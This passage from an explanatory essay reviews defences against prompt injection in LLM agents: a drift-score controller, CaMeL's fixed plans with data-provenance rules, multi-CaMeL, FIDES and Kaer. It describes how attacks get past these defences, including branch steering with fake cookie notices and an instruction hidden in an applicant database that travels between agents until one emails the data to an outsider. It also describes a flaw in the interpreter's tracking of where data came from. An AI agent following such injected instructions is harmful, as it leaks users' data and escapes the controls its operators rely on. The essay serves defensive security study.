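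The inequality looks like |w| ≤ 1 for the room, but it doesn't limit damage in the same way. A smaller bound on the weather makes the room safer, whereas a smaller ε only makes the attacker's text more ordinary. An invoice with one changed digit in the bank account number could send the money to a thief, yet it stays on topic and reads normally, so it might score much lower than a harmless email about a new subject.

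The controller's published algorithm also doesn't enforce the limit, since it never computes ψ for incoming text or rejects text above ε. Jamshidi and colleagues use the assumption to describe attackers who want to avoid detection, which is a sensible way to design difficult tests. But the limit fails two of the four conditions for a meaningful bound, because it doesn't track the damage and nothing enforces it.

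They also assume that at most one of the three models is compromised at a time. But all three read the same untrusted text, so one injection could mislead all of them, and their agreement would then raise the bad response's score. RobustRAG avoids this by giving each call a different passage.

In a test of 500 turns, 172 of which contained attacks, no injection succeeded by the paper's definition. The context drifted in only two turns, and the controller restored it both times. These results are less informative than they look because every version of the defence faced the same schedule of attacks, so the attacks weren't tailored to the controller. Even for attacks of the same kind, zero successes in 172 turns are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.1 percent.

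By the paper's definition, the drift score can't exceed about 0.69, but it was 27.63 in both bad turns. This is the natural logarithm of 10^12, which suggests that the program had replaced a zero probability with 10^−12. The score was close to zero in all the other turns. A score that jumps like this is poor evidence that the context never drifted gradually, which was the danger the controller was meant to prevent.

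### Fixing the plan before reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with CaMeL, which allows any injected text but limits what the text can make the agent do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Monday's meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague:

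1. A planning model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
2. Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It stores the notes as a variable, and the planning model never reads them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
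4. The interpreter records which sources each piece of data came from. Before every action, it checks rules such as "private notes may go only to people who are allowed to read them".

If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the second model may follow it and write a bad summary, but no email is sent, because the program has no step for that and the second model can't add one. In control theory terms, the disturbance set contains everything the tools might return, and the safety property is that the agent takes only actions in the plan. As with limits on outputs, this property holds even if nobody recognises the attack.

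The rules matter when untrusted data can fill in the details of a planned action. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to everyone named in the notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can add a name. The plan already includes sending the email, so only a rule about recipients can stop it from going to the added person. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing CaMeL with sandboxes, which restrict a program's access to the rest of the computer. A sandbox that allows email also allows a plausible email containing secrets, whereas CaMeL can check where the contents came from.

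### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. They measured usefulness on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. With CaMeL on every agent, task success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They didn't switch on any security rules. These could block more actions, so task success may fall further in a real deployment.

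Most failures happened because the planner had to write its plan before reading any data. If the meeting notes refer to another file for the decisions, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that possibility.

On a separate benchmark with 949 attacked tasks for each model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the best reason to use CaMeL with the newest models is its guarantee rather than any improvement on the benchmark.

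Fixed plans are harder to use when an agent operates a screen, because the planner can't predict where a button will be or which windows will be open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches for many possible situations. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on a standard benchmark where agents use tools such as email and calendars directly.

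The protected system reportedly kept up to 57 percent of an unprotected agent's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five plans worked. Trying five plans is reasonable for changing a font, but not for sending money. With a single plan, the system solved 28 percent of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection.

The 19 percent improvement reported for a small model has the same problem, because it comes from comparing the best of three protected plans, at 29.0 percent, with an unprotected score of 24.4 percent. A single protected plan, counted in the same way, scored about 22 percent.

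### How attacks get around a fixed plan

An attacker who can't add an action may still influence which planned action the agent takes. For example, a plan may include closing any cookie notice that appears, and Foerster and colleagues got the agent to click on imitation notices placed inside adverts. They call this *branch steering*. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to check, but attacks still got past both defences. Rules for clicks are also hard to write, because you can't tell what a click at a given position will do without knowing what is there.

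A more serious failure can occur when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider.

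Each agent had kept to a plan based on what it took to be its user's request, but the system as a whole had not. The researchers prove that in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, this can happen for some user request if the agents can pass tool results to each other. Every attack that still succeeded on their benchmark with CaMeL in place worked this way.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction whose text depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. No attack succeeded against any of the five models. The change lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

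The guarantee also requires the interpreter to track data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a flaw that other researchers found in CaMeL's interpreter, and their own interpreter inherits it. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a deadline. If the notes don't mention one, the interpreter may still label the "no" as trusted, although an attacker could have caused it by deleting the deadline. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that CaMeL writes its plans in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes such dependencies hard to check in advance.

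### Letting the plan change safely

Several related designs give the planner more freedom. FIDES, from 2025, has the planner choose one action at a time and hides untrusted tool outputs from it. In the screen tests, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) builds on FIDES with a planner that takes the security rules into account from the start, so the agent needs human approval less often. Fewer approval requests may also improve security, because someone who approves dozens of actions a day is likely to stop reading them carefully.

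*Kaer* (2026) lets an agent revise its plan when a step fails. Only the agent doing the work can observe why the step failed, but an attacker may control that agent, so the planner receives only a reported condition from it, not free text. An attacker can still report a false condition but can't write the new plan.

This comes close to a bounded disturbance in the original sense. Suppose there are eight possible conditions, such as "file not found", and the planner always responds to the same reports in the same way. If the plan can be revised three times, there are at most 8³ = 512 sequences of reports, and a program could check every resulting plan against the rules before the agent starts. Ten revisions would allow about a billion sequences, so the operator would also have to limit how often the plan can change.
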